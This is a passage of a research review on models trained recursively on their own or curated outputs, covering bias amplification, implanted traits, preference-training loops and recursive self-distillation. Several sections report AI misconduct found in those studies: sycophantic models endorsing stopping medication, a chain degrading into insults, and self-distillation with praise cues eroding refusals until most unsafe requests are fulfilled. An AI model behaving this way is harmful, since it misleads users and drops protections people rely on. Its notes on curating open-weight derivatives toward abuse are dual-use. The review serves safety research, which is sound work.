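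In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied learners that always pick the most probable hypothesis. Under their assumptions, the chain of generations settles on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior, so a slight initial preference becomes a certainty. If somebody filters the data between generations, the chain settles on a peak among the hypotheses that the filter allows.

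In both versions, imitation draws models towards their own starting assumptions and away from the original data. A harmful dataset fed to the first model should therefore lose its influence over generations if the starting model tends to give civil answers, but imitation could exaggerate any harmful tendency the starting model already has.

Ren and colleagues tested the theory on harmless biases. In one experiment, a language model wrote 20 acronyms in each generation after reading the previous generation's 20 as examples. The model preferred acronyms that were also common words. When half the first set were common words, the share of common words rose to 96% by the end. When the researchers passed on only acronyms that weren't common words, the share ended at 50%.

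They also retrained Llama-2-7B for several rounds on its own answers, which another model had ranked for helpfulness. The answers grew longer as training went on, and telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth. An unintended bias toward longer answers was growing alongside the intended improvement. The same could happen with toxicity, but these experiments didn't measure it.

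The theory assumes that every generation begins with the same prior, which fits restarted training but not continued training. Neural networks are also far from ideal Bayesian learners, as *Eliciting the Priors* acknowledges. A learner relies less on its prior when it sees more data. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) applies the theory to fine-tuning with 50,000 passages per generation, and describes this amount as enough to slow the growth of bias but not stop it.

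Chains are harder to predict when the learners have different biases. Simulations in *When extremists win* suggest that the learners with the most extreme biases distort the whole chain. If this also holds for language models, a few heavily altered derivatives could have an outsized influence on the models that learn from them.

### Why selection is more powerful

Selection can increase harm even if every model copies perfectly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) bases its theory on the choices that users of image generators routinely make. Midjourney offers four pictures for each prompt, and the user asks for a larger version of a favourite. The research dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users enlarged, so a model trained on it learns from their choices.

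In the theory, a model with output probabilities p(x) produces K outputs, and a person picks one. Each output has an appeal, r(x), and the person picks it with probability proportional to e^r(x). The next model trains only on the picks and is assumed to learn their proportions exactly.

To enter the new training set, an output must first appear and then beat K − 1 rivals. Averaging over all possible rivals, selection multiplies its probability by

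H(x) = average of K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the K − 1 rivals)

If K is 1, there is no choice, H(x) is 1 and the model simply copies. H(x) can never exceed K, so choosing one output in four can at most quadruple an output's probability in a round. As K grows, the bottom of the fraction approaches K times the average of e^r. The two Ks cancel, leaving

new p(x) = p(x) e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

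The next model's probabilities are therefore the old model's, each multiplied by e^(r(x)) and then rescaled so that they add up to 1. After t rounds, the probabilities are proportional to p₀(x) e^(t·r(x)), where p₀ is the original model.

This is also the solution to a standard problem in preference training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers commonly use to make chatbots give answers people like, trains a model to have a high average r without straying too far from the original. A number β sets the penalty for straying, and the ideal solution is proportional to p₀(x) e^(r(x)/β). Ferbach and colleagues point out that t rounds of selection are therefore equivalent to one round of preference training with β = 1/t.

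People who pick and share toxic outputs are thus doing preference training for toxicity, even if none of them knows what preference training is. But someone who wants a toxic model and has a program to score outputs could get the same result from a single training run. In this theory, the loop matters more for what a crowd might do unintentionally than for what a determined individual could do.

Selection also destroys variety. Ferbach and colleagues proved that each round raises the average of e^r by at least

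(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / e^r*

where r* is the highest appeal of anything the original model produces. While some outputs are more appealing than others, the variance is above zero and the average keeps rising. But it can't rise above e^r*, so the differences must eventually disappear. Only the most appealing outputs remain, in the proportions they had relative to one another in the original model. Selection in this theory can make the worst outputs of the original model common, but it can't invent worse ones.

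Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated this with a model that generated small pictures in ten classes. They favoured pictures that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes, and within ten rounds the output collapsed towards aeroplanes. Then they favoured pictures that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class. Some classes still grew at the expense of others, because the classifier was more confident about them. Toxicity could spread in the same way if people chose funny or shocking outputs and those outputs were toxic more often than the rest.

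### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for any real community. Suppose that 1% of the original model's outputs are toxic and that curators find toxic outputs one unit of r more appealing than harmless ones. Offered one of each, curators would pick the toxic one 73% of the time. With large K, each round multiplies the odds of a toxic output by e, or about 2.72. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach about 1.5 to 1 after five rounds, when about 60% of outputs are toxic.

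The table also shows what happens if curators choose among only four outputs, if they prefer harmless outputs by the same amount, and if each training set includes fixed data that are 1% toxic. Each figure is the percentage of outputs that are toxic.

| Training data | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All curated for toxicity, large K | 1 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 16.9 | 35.5 | 60 | 100 |
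| All curated for toxicity, K = 4 | 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 11.9 | 20.9 | 100 |
| Half curated, half fixed, large K | 1 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 7.8 | 23 |
| One-fifth curated, the rest fixed, large K | 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| All curated against toxicity, large K | 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 |

The gap between 23% and 1.7% looks out of proportion to the change in the mix because that change crosses the point where toxicity starts to compound. While toxic outputs are rare, selection multiplies their share by 2.72, but only in the curated part of the training data. If that part is half of the data, toxicity from the previous model grows by a factor of 0.5 × 2.72 = 1.36 per round. If it is a fifth, the factor is 0.54, and the toxicity would die out if the fixed data didn't keep supplying more. The factor reaches 1 when the curated share is 1/2.72, or about 37%.

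Above the tipping point, the quality of the fixed data makes little difference. Even if half the training set were free of toxicity, the toxic share would still settle at about 21%, provided the original model produced any toxic output. Human data therefore help mainly by reducing the fraction of the training set that curators control.

Ferbach and colleagues proved a more general limit on how far the model can move from the fixed data, but it applies only if curated outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of outputs each curated one is chosen from. If each is chosen from four, the limit requires less than a quarter. In their picture experiment, a mix with one-third curated data kept the ten classes roughly equal, though the pictures still became somewhat more appealing by the classifier's standard.

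### Curators who disagree

So far, all the curators have had the same taste. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) considered two groups with different tastes, one of which makes a fraction q of the choices. If their tastes differ enough, the model settles on a mixture in which roughly a fraction q of the output suits that first group. Neither group's favourites disappear, even without human data.

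The strength of people's preferences matters as well as their numbers. Suppose that 5% of choices favour toxic outputs and 95% favour harmless ones, again with large K. If both groups have a preference of one unit, toxicity dies out. If both have a preference of five units, so that they nearly always pick the kind they like, toxicity settles at about 4.4%, whether it started at 1% or 60%. More generally, when both preferences have strength s, rare toxicity grows if the share of choices favouring it exceeds 1/(1 + e^s), which is 27% for one unit and 0.7% for five. A small group can thus keep toxicity going in a shared model, but it can't make the model mostly toxic while everyone else keeps choosing against it.

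Some curators may want to spoil the model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied a loop in which a fraction of the curators are hostile. If hostile and genuine tastes are positively correlated, the model still becomes more appealing to genuine users. If the correlation is negative, its appeal to them may instead fall or fluctuate. They also found that adding human data isn't a sufficient defence. This is consistent with the worked example, where fixed data limited the toxic share but didn't remove the pressure raising it.

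### Shifting tastes and connected models

People's tastes may also change as they use a model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, assume that curators' preferences drift towards whatever the model currently produces. When the loop uses only curated output, any one kind of output can take over if it has a large enough head start. The model produces more of that kind, people come to like it more, and they select it more often.

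In the main experiment, curators who initially preferred aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes in an image generator's output from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. Curators who initially preferred cats pushed the generator towards cats. When ordinary pictures made up 90% of each training set, all classes stayed close to equal in both cases. The drift in the curators' taste may have contributed little, since changing its speed didn't change the overall pattern.

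Wei and colleagues proved that with enough fixed data, the loop reaches the same outcome from any starting point. But at the preference strength used in their experiment, the proof only applies if curated data make up less than one part in 10 billion of the training set. The loop was stable with 10%, so the real limit must be far looser, but we can't tell from the theory where it is.

For toxicity, this kind of drift would tend to reinforce whatever is already common, as users become more attached to the output they are used to, whether harmless or abusive. The theory leaves out boredom, which could lead people to look for more extreme material than the model usually gives them.

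Models also learn from each other's outputs. Zhang and colleagues analysed two models that train partly on each other's data and found that more curation can make a model worse by its own users' standards. They tested this on two image generators, one whose users preferred warm colours and one whose users preferred cool colours. Raising the curated share of the first model's training data from 50% to 60% made its pictures more appealing to its own users when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the other model, but less appealing when much more did.

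The extra curated data included pictures from the other model, which leaned towards the opposite taste. But the mathematics shows that curation can backfire even when the curated data favour the desired outputs, because changing the first model alters the second, which then affects the first. A community that carefully selected safe outputs could therefore get disappointing results if it also trained on a lot of data from models with different users. The experiment doesn't show how likely this is for toxicity, because colour preferences are a much simpler case.

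### How well do the assumptions fit open models?

In these theories, harm keeps growing only if people keep selecting in the same direction and someone trains the model on their choices every round. If the selection stopped after five rounds in the worked example, toxicity would stay at 60%. The growth therefore depends on selection from outside the loop, even though no new toxic text enters from outside. A scoring program could replace the human curators and make the selections automatically. It could also compare thousands of outputs at a time, so the large-K figures would be more realistic for a program than for people choosing among four outputs.

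The assumption that each model fits its training data exactly is less realistic, because light fine-tuning leaves a model somewhere between its starting point and its new data. We can roughly represent this by treating each new model as half its starting model and half the curated data. If each round restarts from the original model, that model acts like the fixed data in the table, so toxicity reaches 7.8% after five rounds and eventually settles near 23%. If each round continues from the latest model, nothing pulls toxicity back, so it reaches about 17% after five rounds and keeps rising towards 100%. Someone who repeatedly downloads and retrains the latest derivative is therefore closer to the dangerous case than someone who returns to the original model each time.

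The selection theory also treats outputs as separate items whose probabilities go up or down. It ignores generalisation, so it wouldn't predict the broad misalignment that followed training on insecure code. Training can make a model produce outputs that its predecessor almost never did, so the claim that selection can't create outputs worse than the original model's worst is too reassuring for language models. But generalisation could also limit the growth of harm, for example if safe examples on one subject made a model safer on others.

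Another weak point is the assumption that curators share one pool of data. Falahati and colleagues' result, in which a minority gets roughly its share of the output, depends on everybody curating for the same model. Open weights let a group with unusual tastes make its own copy of a model and ignore everyone else's choices. Ferbach and colleagues' assumption of a single taste may be fairly accurate within such a group, and toxicity could grow quickly in its copy while declining in the models most people use.

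## Does harm grow when each generation learns from the last one's outputs?

Only one published experiment appears to have tracked toxic language through many rounds of retraining, and toxicity didn't rise. Other researchers have tracked political slant, gender stereotypes and various implanted personalities, and some of these traits grew. The conditions under which they grew are probably a better guide to abusive models than the one toxicity result, which dates from 2022.

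### Toxicity stayed level in GPT-2

Taori and Hashimoto, who proved the limit on accumulated bias, also tested repeated retraining on sentences from RealToxicityPrompts. They first fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on 20,000 sentences written by people. In each of the next 13 rounds, they added 1,000 more human-written sentences and 4,000 that the latest model had completed from human-written openings. Each time, they fine-tuned the original GPT-2 again on everything collected so far. They used a classifier called Detoxify to measure the share of the model's completions that were toxic.

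The human completions were toxic 23% of the time, and the first fine-tuned model's were toxic 14.5% of the time. With nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the more likely candidates, the rate was still 14.5% after 13 rounds. With beam search, which looks for the most likely completion as a whole, the rate fell to 11.5%.

Repetition changed much more. Taori and Hashimoto used the number of quotation marks as a rough measure of repetition, because GPT-2's repetitive passages often contained many. The average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per completion with beam search, but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling. Larger versions of GPT-2 behaved similarly. The paper's introduction is easy to misread because it lists toxicity among the biases that amplified, although the only change in toxicity was a decrease.

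Under nucleus sampling, the rate of toxic outputs stayed level because two opposite changes cancelled out. By the last round, models had written 52,000 of the 85,000 training sentences. If 14.5% of those were toxic, the toxic share of the whole collection had fallen from 23% to about 18%. But later models had more data to learn from and matched it more closely, which made up for the decline. The two effects might not cancel with other amounts of data.

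This set-up resembles an accidental loop, because fresh human text kept arriving, nobody selected the worst outputs, and the first model was only moderately toxic. Someone could instead start with a model tuned for abuse and train each successor only on its predecessor's output. Nobody appears to have published a test of that on a current model.

### Political slant grew in the same model

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tracked GPT-2's political slant through ten generations and found that it grew. (This is not the OpenAI team that identified the "toxic persona".) They first fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. They then had the model continue the title and each successive passage of every article. They joined the continuations into 1,518 synthetic articles and trained the next generation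 only on these. A separate classifier labelled each article's slant.

Before any fine-tuning, 46.8% of GPT-2's articles were right-leaning and 47.9% were centrist, leaving about 5% left-leaning. After training on the balanced human articles, 53.7% were right-leaning. That share rose to 67.6% by the sixth generation and then levelled off. The centrist share stayed at around 35%, so the right-leaning share grew mainly by displacing the few left-leaning articles.

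The way the model chose its words may explain much of the difference from the toxicity result. Wang and colleagues used deterministic generation, so the model never picked a word at random. This exaggerates a mild lean, as always choosing the likeliest label for a photograph does, but it tends to suppress toxicity.

The later scores are also hard to interpret because the text became incoherent. By the tenth generation, a synthetic article about immigration was mostly the words "the president" repeated. The classifier gave it a 58% chance of being right-leaning, but it is hard to see any political leaning in such text.

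Wang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They trained each model for five times as long, so that it nearly memorised its data. Taori and Hashimoto had found that this steadied beam search. It slowed the growth in slant at first, but didn't prevent it in later generations, and it made the text worse.
- They kept a random 10% of the human articles in every round. The right-leaning share ended at 41.9%, below where it had started, and the text held up.
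- They kept all the earlier training data and added the new articles to it. This worked about as well, with a final share of 42.7%.

A second experiment started with 1,518 human articles, all centrist, and kept 10% of them in each round. The centrist share of the model's output still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that bias can grow without model collapse. A simpler reading is that kept data pull a model towards whatever they contain, since the model was moving towards the all-centrist articles. If so, keeping ordinary text would help, but keeping a stock of abusive posts would make the harm worse.

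They also looked for neurons whose weights changed along with slant or with text quality. They found 3,243 for slant and 1,033 for quality, with 389 in both groups. Two unrelated groups of those sizes, drawn from GPT-2's 9,216 neurons, would share about 364 by chance, so the overlap suggests that slant and collapse are largely separate processes. The study's main weakness is that they ran each condition only once. The 66 models in the analysis come from six chains of 11 generations, one for each combination of starting data and remedy.

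### The direction of drift depends on the human data

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) used more recent models and ran each chain five times. In each of 20 generations, they fine-tuned a fresh small model from one of four families on posts from a growing pool, then added the model's posts to the pool along with new human ones. In the political experiment, the human posts were tweets by US senators, in five mixtures ranging from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing.

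The same procedure reduced, amplified or reversed the political lean, depending on the mixture. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing data both led to milder tweets. Moderately left-wing data led to tweets further to the left, while moderately right-wing data led to slightly left-wing tweets.

All of these results could arise if the loop pulls the tweets toward the models' natural lean, or prior, as the theory of iterated learning predicts. Suppose that the scale runs from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), that the models' natural lean is −2, and that the loop moves the tweets halfway there. Data at −10 and +10 would end up at −6 and +4, so both become milder. Data at −1 would end up at −1.5, which counts as amplification, and data at +1 would end up at −0.5, which counts as a reversal. The same pull would also explain why GPT-2, which favoured the right before fine-tuning, drifted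 to the right.

Extreme tweets from both sides became rarer over the generations, and neutral ones replaced them. This gives some hope that toxicity would fall too, since abuse is an extreme kind of writing, but Kovač and colleagues didn't measure toxicity.

They did measure quality and variety, in 1,600 chains built from 800 small collections of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. Collections deteriorated more if their vocabulary was varied and less if their quality was higher. A wider range of meanings also helped to preserve quality. In one set of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of the new posts were model-made, and the losses stopped getting worse once the share reached a half.

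When one model trained on all three kinds of text, each kind deteriorated largely independently of the others. Of 21 statistically significant links between properties of the human data and later losses in quality and variety, only three crossed from one kind of text to another. So a loop running on an abusive forum might have little effect on how a model writes encyclopaedia entries. However, these links concern only quality and variety, and the experiments on broad misalignment showed that harmful aims can spread from one subject to many others.

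### Implanted traits usually fade or stay level

The most thorough test so far comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. They gave Qwen3 and Llama 3 models one of seven traits and then trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive manner
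- superstitious optimism, which they call "lucky"
- hopelessness
- sycophancy
- misanthropy
- pessimism about shares in the chipmaker Nvidia
- misalignment, taught through reckless financial advice

The traits came from a small set of written examples, typically a few dozen. The resulting "seed model" produced the training data for the first cycle. In one method, instruction-following models answered ordinary requests for advice. In another, models wrote free-form documents from neutral openings such as "Teenager wins national science competition", to imitate text that developers collect from the web. Unless stated otherwise, training restarted in every cycle.

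GPT-4o-mini scored each model's answers to 12 questions per trait, from 1 to 100, for the strength of the trait and for coherence. If s(M) is the average trait score of model M, a chain counted as amplification when

s(Mⱼ) − s(seed model) ≥ 15 for at least one cycle j ≥ 4

This test is fairly easy to pass, because one high score late in the chain is enough. Even so, only 12 of the 270 document chains (4.4%) passed. Five of these involved bliss, five Nvidia and two misalignment.

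In the chat experiments, whether a trait grew depended on small differences in the amount of training data. The lucky trait grew in Qwen3-4B when the seed model had trained on 24 examples and each later model on 30 or 40. With 26 seed examples, it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Hopelessness reached scores between 83 and 99 with certain numbers of seed examples, but returned to the original model's score of about 2 with neighbouring numbers. Misalignment showed no sustained growth in these experiments.

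Bliss didn't grow more when the models trained on more data. With 250 or 1,000 new examples per cycle, it stayed roughly level, and in some chains it lasted at least 20 cycles. Sampling error probably explains part of this. If half of a model's answers show a trait, the share in a random sample of 30 will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a sample of 1,000. Small samples therefore make a trait more likely to surge or die out. Training on fewer examples also changes the new model's original behavior less, which would explain why so many of the chains with small samples faded.

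Roe and colleagues then reran the chat settings that had produced amplification, using new random seeds, which change the sampled answers and the course of training. When they reused the same seed model, 43 of 170 reruns amplified again. Of those 43, 36 came from the 60 reruns for hopelessness. When they also retrained the seed model, only 1 of 170 reruns amplified again.

The second figure makes amplification look rarer than it may be. Near the threshold, two more seed examples could turn a model with almost no hopelessness into one with a lot. Many of the retrained seed models therefore never acquired the trait, so their reruns had nothing to amplify. The 43 of 170 figure is more informative, and it suggests that some seed models are prone to amplification. Amplification in document chains was also somewhat more robust, since it persisted in several of them when the training settings changed.

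### Growth usually costs coherence

The models with the strongest traits often wrote very bad text. One model with the "lucky" trait scored near the maximum by answering almost entirely with lucky emojis. A "hopeless" 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated "I'm sorry" in loops, and some "hopeless" Qwen models only repeated the user's question. Roe and colleagues call this trade-off a natural shield, because a model with an extreme trait is usually also useless.

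Amplified sycophantic models repeated the same patterns of praise but remained fluent, and they endorsed plans to stop taking medication or to replace surgery with essential oils. A coherence score would have been little help in detecting these endorsements.

It may also protect less well against abuse than against dangerous expertise. Instructions for a complicated crime have to be accurate and in the right order, while an insult can be short and repetitive and still hurt. In one amplified misalignment chain, out of 270 chains in total, the documents shrank to brief, repetitive insults, including "You're just a waste of space". The seed examples had been about misaligned advice, so this chain is the closest the experiments come to showing toxic language growing in a recent model.

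### Preference training makes traits compound

The third method gave very different results. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a common way to train a model on people's choices. Each example consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training minimises

−log σ( β [ log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this round of training, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The expression gets smaller as training makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. As before, β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

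Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, while DPO also trains it away from rejected answers. In each cycle, Roe and colleagues took the chosen answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. This simulates a public that always prefers the latest model. If that model happens to be a little more superstitious than the original, the training rewards superstition, even if nobody likes the trait itself.

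The results depended on where each cycle started. A simplified calculation shows why. Let g be the gap in some trait between the latest model and the original, and suppose that a round of DPO moves the model by s × g in the direction of the trait. In continued training, the new gap is

g + sg = (1 + s)g

which is always larger than g. In restarted training, the model begins again with no gap, so the new gap is only sg. That is smaller than g unless a single round is strong enough to overshoot the model that supplied the chosen answers. With s = 0.5 and a gap of 10 points, continued training would give 15, 22.5 and 34 points over three cycles. Restarted training would give 5, 2.5 and 1.25.

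In the continued runs on Qwen3-4B, the lucky and bliss traits grew under a wide range of settings, sometimes nearly to their maximum. Misanthropy grew moderately. Misalignment, the most worrying of these traits, rose only slightly, though longer or more intensive training might have changed that. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles earlier instead of the original model.

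Restarting from the original model removed almost all of this growth. The exception was a restarted run with a constant learning rate and a large dataset in each cycle, where the score stopped rising after the second cycle. This fits the calculation reasonably well, since stronger training means a larger s, but real training also reaches limits that the formula leaves out.

Continued training wasn't enough to cause growth without the preference pairs. Roe and colleagues trained one model repeatedly on its own documents, with no restarts, and found no significant amplification. In the chat experiments on hopelessness, continued and restarted training gave a similar mix of growth and decline. Compounding seems to need both training that starts each generation from the previous one's model and a judgement that keeps favouring the newer outputs. That judgement comes from outside the model, as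 in the theory of selection.

Controlling for the effect of continued training requires a chain that keeps training on the first cycle's pairs, and Roe and colleagues don't report one. The restarted runs can't replace it, because each of their models had only one round of training.

DPO also avoided some of the loss of coherence. Most lucky models kept fairly high coherence scores as the trait grew, and their answers became more varied at first. But their sentences were much shorter by the fourth cycle, and the most aggressive settings produced nonsense. Roe and colleagues are most concerned about continued DPO because a model can become considerably more extreme and still seem to work. They recommend limiting how many rounds build on one another, though people who retrain downloaded derivatives can ignore that advice.

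All of these experiments are small. Twelve questions per trait can't cover every way a trait might appear, the conversations had only one turn, and each cycle used at most about a thousand examples. Roe and colleagues also didn't have anyone pick out the most extreme outputs to train the next model, which is what people who want an abusive model would do.

### Gender bias rose, but not unnoticed

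Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, compared how restarted and continued training affect a bias already in the data. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions. Then they had it write new biographies and trained on those for five rounds.

The model wrote the biographies in two ways. In one, it continued the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography, so nearly half of the resulting text was human-written. In the other, it was given three real biographies from one profession and wrote a new one.

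To measure bias, they showed the model real biographies and had it choose between the person's actual profession and a related one, such as attorney or paralegal. For each profession, they subtracted its success rate for women from its success rate for men. The overall gap is the square root of the average squared difference:

gap = √(average of (men's rate − women's rate)² over the 28 professions)

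The table shows this gap in percentage points. The last column gives the final score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The model scored 42.1% on it at the start, and random guessing would score about 25%.

| Training | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Final MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, real openings | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Continued, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
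| Restarted, real openings | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Restarted, three examples | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |
| Continued, human text only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – | 34.6% |

The gap in the human-text control stayed between 11 and 13 points, so more training on biographies can't by itself explain the larger gaps in the other rows. The gap changed a great deal for some professions. In the continued chain with real openings, the model at first recognised male attorneys 20.5 points more often than female ones, and after five rounds the difference was 49 points. For nurses, the gap in favour of women grew from 9 to 43 points.

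But the gap didn't grow steadily. When each round restarted training from the same checkpoint and used real openings, the whole increase came in the first round. In the terms used for toxicity, that looks more like a one-off jump that persisted than like amplification. The restarted chain with three examples is better evidence of growth, since its gap rose from 16.4 to 19.7 between the first and fourth rounds. In the continued chain with three examples, the gap rose and then fell almost to its starting level. By then the model scored no better than guessing on MMLU and had become worse at recognising professions. A model that can't tell nurses from physicians will show less bias about them, so a smaller gap doesn't always mean the model has improved.

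Results for a single profession can also change the overall gap. In the first restarted round with real openings, the difference for people who work as models jumped from 7 to 46 points, and in the next round it reversed. Leaving out that profession cuts the first-round increase in the overall gap from 4.3 points to about 2.1. Proskurina and colleagues report no repeat runs that would show how much of this is chance. Their other tests of bias don't fully agree. In the continued chain with real openings, the score on one benchmark doubled, while the model's preference for stereotyped sentences on another fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.6%.

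They conclude that bias increases before the usual signs of model collapse appear. Part of their evidence is perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. In the continued chain with real openings, it improved from 16.1 to 10.6 while the gap widened. However, they measured perplexity on each round's own training data. Model-made biographies tend to be more predictable than human ones, so the score could improve while the model got worse at predicting what people write. Wang and colleagues also saw GPT-2's perplexity fall as its articles turned into repetition.

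The results are very different when perplexity is measured on fresh human text. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compared chains trained on their own output with matching chains trained on human text. By the fifth generation, perplexity on held-out human text was higher in the self-trained chains than in the matching ones, by a factor of 2.13 for Pythia-160M and 1.46 for Gemma-2-2B. A developer who tested its models this way would notice the decline.

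Falling MMLU scores were also a warning sign. By the fourth round, when the gap peaked at 20.4 points, the model had lost about half of its advantage over guessing. Most of that loss probably came from training only on biographies, because the human-text control had lost almost as much after the same number of extra rounds. The claim of a silent increase is best supported by the first restarted round with real openings, where the gap widened and MMLU didn't change. After that, ordinary tests on the continued models would have shown that something was wrong, though not that it involved gender.

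### Traits that a model already had

These experiments may disagree in large part because only some of the starting models already leaned towards the trait being studied. GPT-2 favoured right-leaning articles before Wang and colleagues trained it, and Qwen2.5-0.5B had a gender gap of 10.3 points before it was trained on any of the biographies. Both tendencies grew. Most of the traits in Roe and colleagues' experiments were new to the models that received them, and without preference training they usually faded or stayed level. Iterated-learning theory would predict this pattern.

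Hopelessness doesn't fit well, because it was almost absent from the original Qwen and Llama models yet amplified most reliably in the reruns. The amplified outputs were mostly repetitive loops, so the chains may have been breaking down in a common way that the judge scored as despair. The gender experiment doesn't fit cleanly either, because training on the human biographies had widened the gap before the loop began.

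If toxicity follows the general pattern, an abusive style trained into a civil model should weaken or hold steady when each generation starts again from the original model. It could still grow if people kept choosing the more abusive outputs and continued training from the latest version.

It is less clear which behaviour counts as a chatbot's own. If repeated training on model outputs moves a chatbot back towards its behaviour before safety tuning, toxicity could rise without any abusive text in the training data, but only to the pre-trained model's rate. This would resemble the forgetting that Hawkins and colleagues suggested.

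## Can a model lose its safeguards by training on its own harmless outputs?

Experiments with Alpaca and Dolly showed that one round of harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. If repeated training on the model's own harmless answers kept weakening its refusals, the loop could start without any toxic data. Recent experiments show that refusals can weaken this way under some conditions, but they measure the loss of refusals, not a growth in abuse.

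### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a prompt and extra context, such as an instruction or a comment on an answer. The student receives only the prompt and learns to answer as the teacher would. The aim is to make the model behave as if the context were always there. Meta used a method like this in Llama 2's safety training.

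At each point in an answer, the teacher gives every possible next word w a probability T(w), and the student gives it S(w). In one version, training minimises

sum over all w of T(w) × log(T(w) / S(w))

added up over the whole answer. The sum is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. The procedure becomes recursive if the updated student then serves as the next teacher.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) applied the recursive version to two open 14-billion-parameter models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The prompts were 20 harmful requests that both models initially refused or answered safely. The extra context was a short cue that never changed: a word of praise, an irrelevant remark about liking owls or, as a control, an instruction not to help. Each update used one prompt and one freshly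 written answer, making it a very small generation of continued training.

They then tested the models on two other sets of requests. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe requests, and a judge model counts how many the tested model fulfils. StrongREJECT has 313, and a judge scores the harm in each answer from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of SORRY-Bench requests fulfilled when the cue was praise and the teacher wrote the training answers.

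| Prompts used in training | Phi-4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26% | 31% |
| 20 harmful | 94% | 97% |
| 5 harmful, 15 random harmless | 90% | 72% |
| Harmless, chosen as likely to raise compliance | 70% | 83% |
| Harmless, chosen as unlikely to raise it | 55% | 28% |

With the 20 harmful prompts, Phi-4 reached 94% compliance after only four passes (80 updates), and Qwen3 did so after six (120 updates). When the student wrote the answers instead, compliance reached 47% to 57% after 30 to 50 passes. The remark about owls had similarly large effects, while the instruction not to help left compliance about the same or reduced it. Larger Qwen3 models changed more. Compliance rose by 64 percentage points in the 32-billion-parameter version and fell slightly in the smallest, 0.6-billion-parameter version.

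These figures come from the pass in each run with the highest harm scores on a separate set of questions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues excluded any pass where more than 5% of answers were gibberish. Models that trained for long enough produced gibberish, such as endless repetitions of the cue, but at the reported passes their scores in school mathematics and instruction-following had not dropped. Incoherence limited the most extreme models in Roe and colleagues' experiments, but it gave no protection here.

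They also tried a more realistic context, in which another model played an enthusiastic or practical-minded user. This simulated user had instructions to accept refusals and give only positive feedback, but Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64%. The user praised every response, so it praised refusals at first and harmful answers later.

### How harmless was the training data?

The model's answers were all safe at first, but it wrote new ones before every update. Once it began to comply with the 20 harmful requests, it was training on its own harmful answers. Harmless outputs were enough to start weakening its safeguards, but harmful ones may have caused much of the later weakening.

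The runs with only harmless prompts are better evidence that a model can lose its safeguards without harmful data. Random harmless prompts didn't weaken the safeguards in early trials, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an automated search to find harmless prompts that would. Training with these prompts raised SORRY-Bench compliance to 70% and 83%. StrongREJECT scores were only 21% for Phi-4 and 24% for Qwen3, which suggests that many of the new answers complied without giving much dangerous help.

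The last row of the table is puzzling. The same search also picked the harmless prompts that seemed least likely to do damage, but training on those still doubled Phi-4's compliance. So I would not assume that random harmless prompts are safe for every model.

### Why the loop matters

Two controls show that the loop itself caused the rise in compliance. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 20 safe answers slightly reduced compliance, and self-distillation from a teacher frozen at its original weights didn't increase it. Roe and colleagues had no such control, so this is the clearest case so far of amplification in a safety-related behaviour. However, the controls cover only the version with praise and teacher-written answers.

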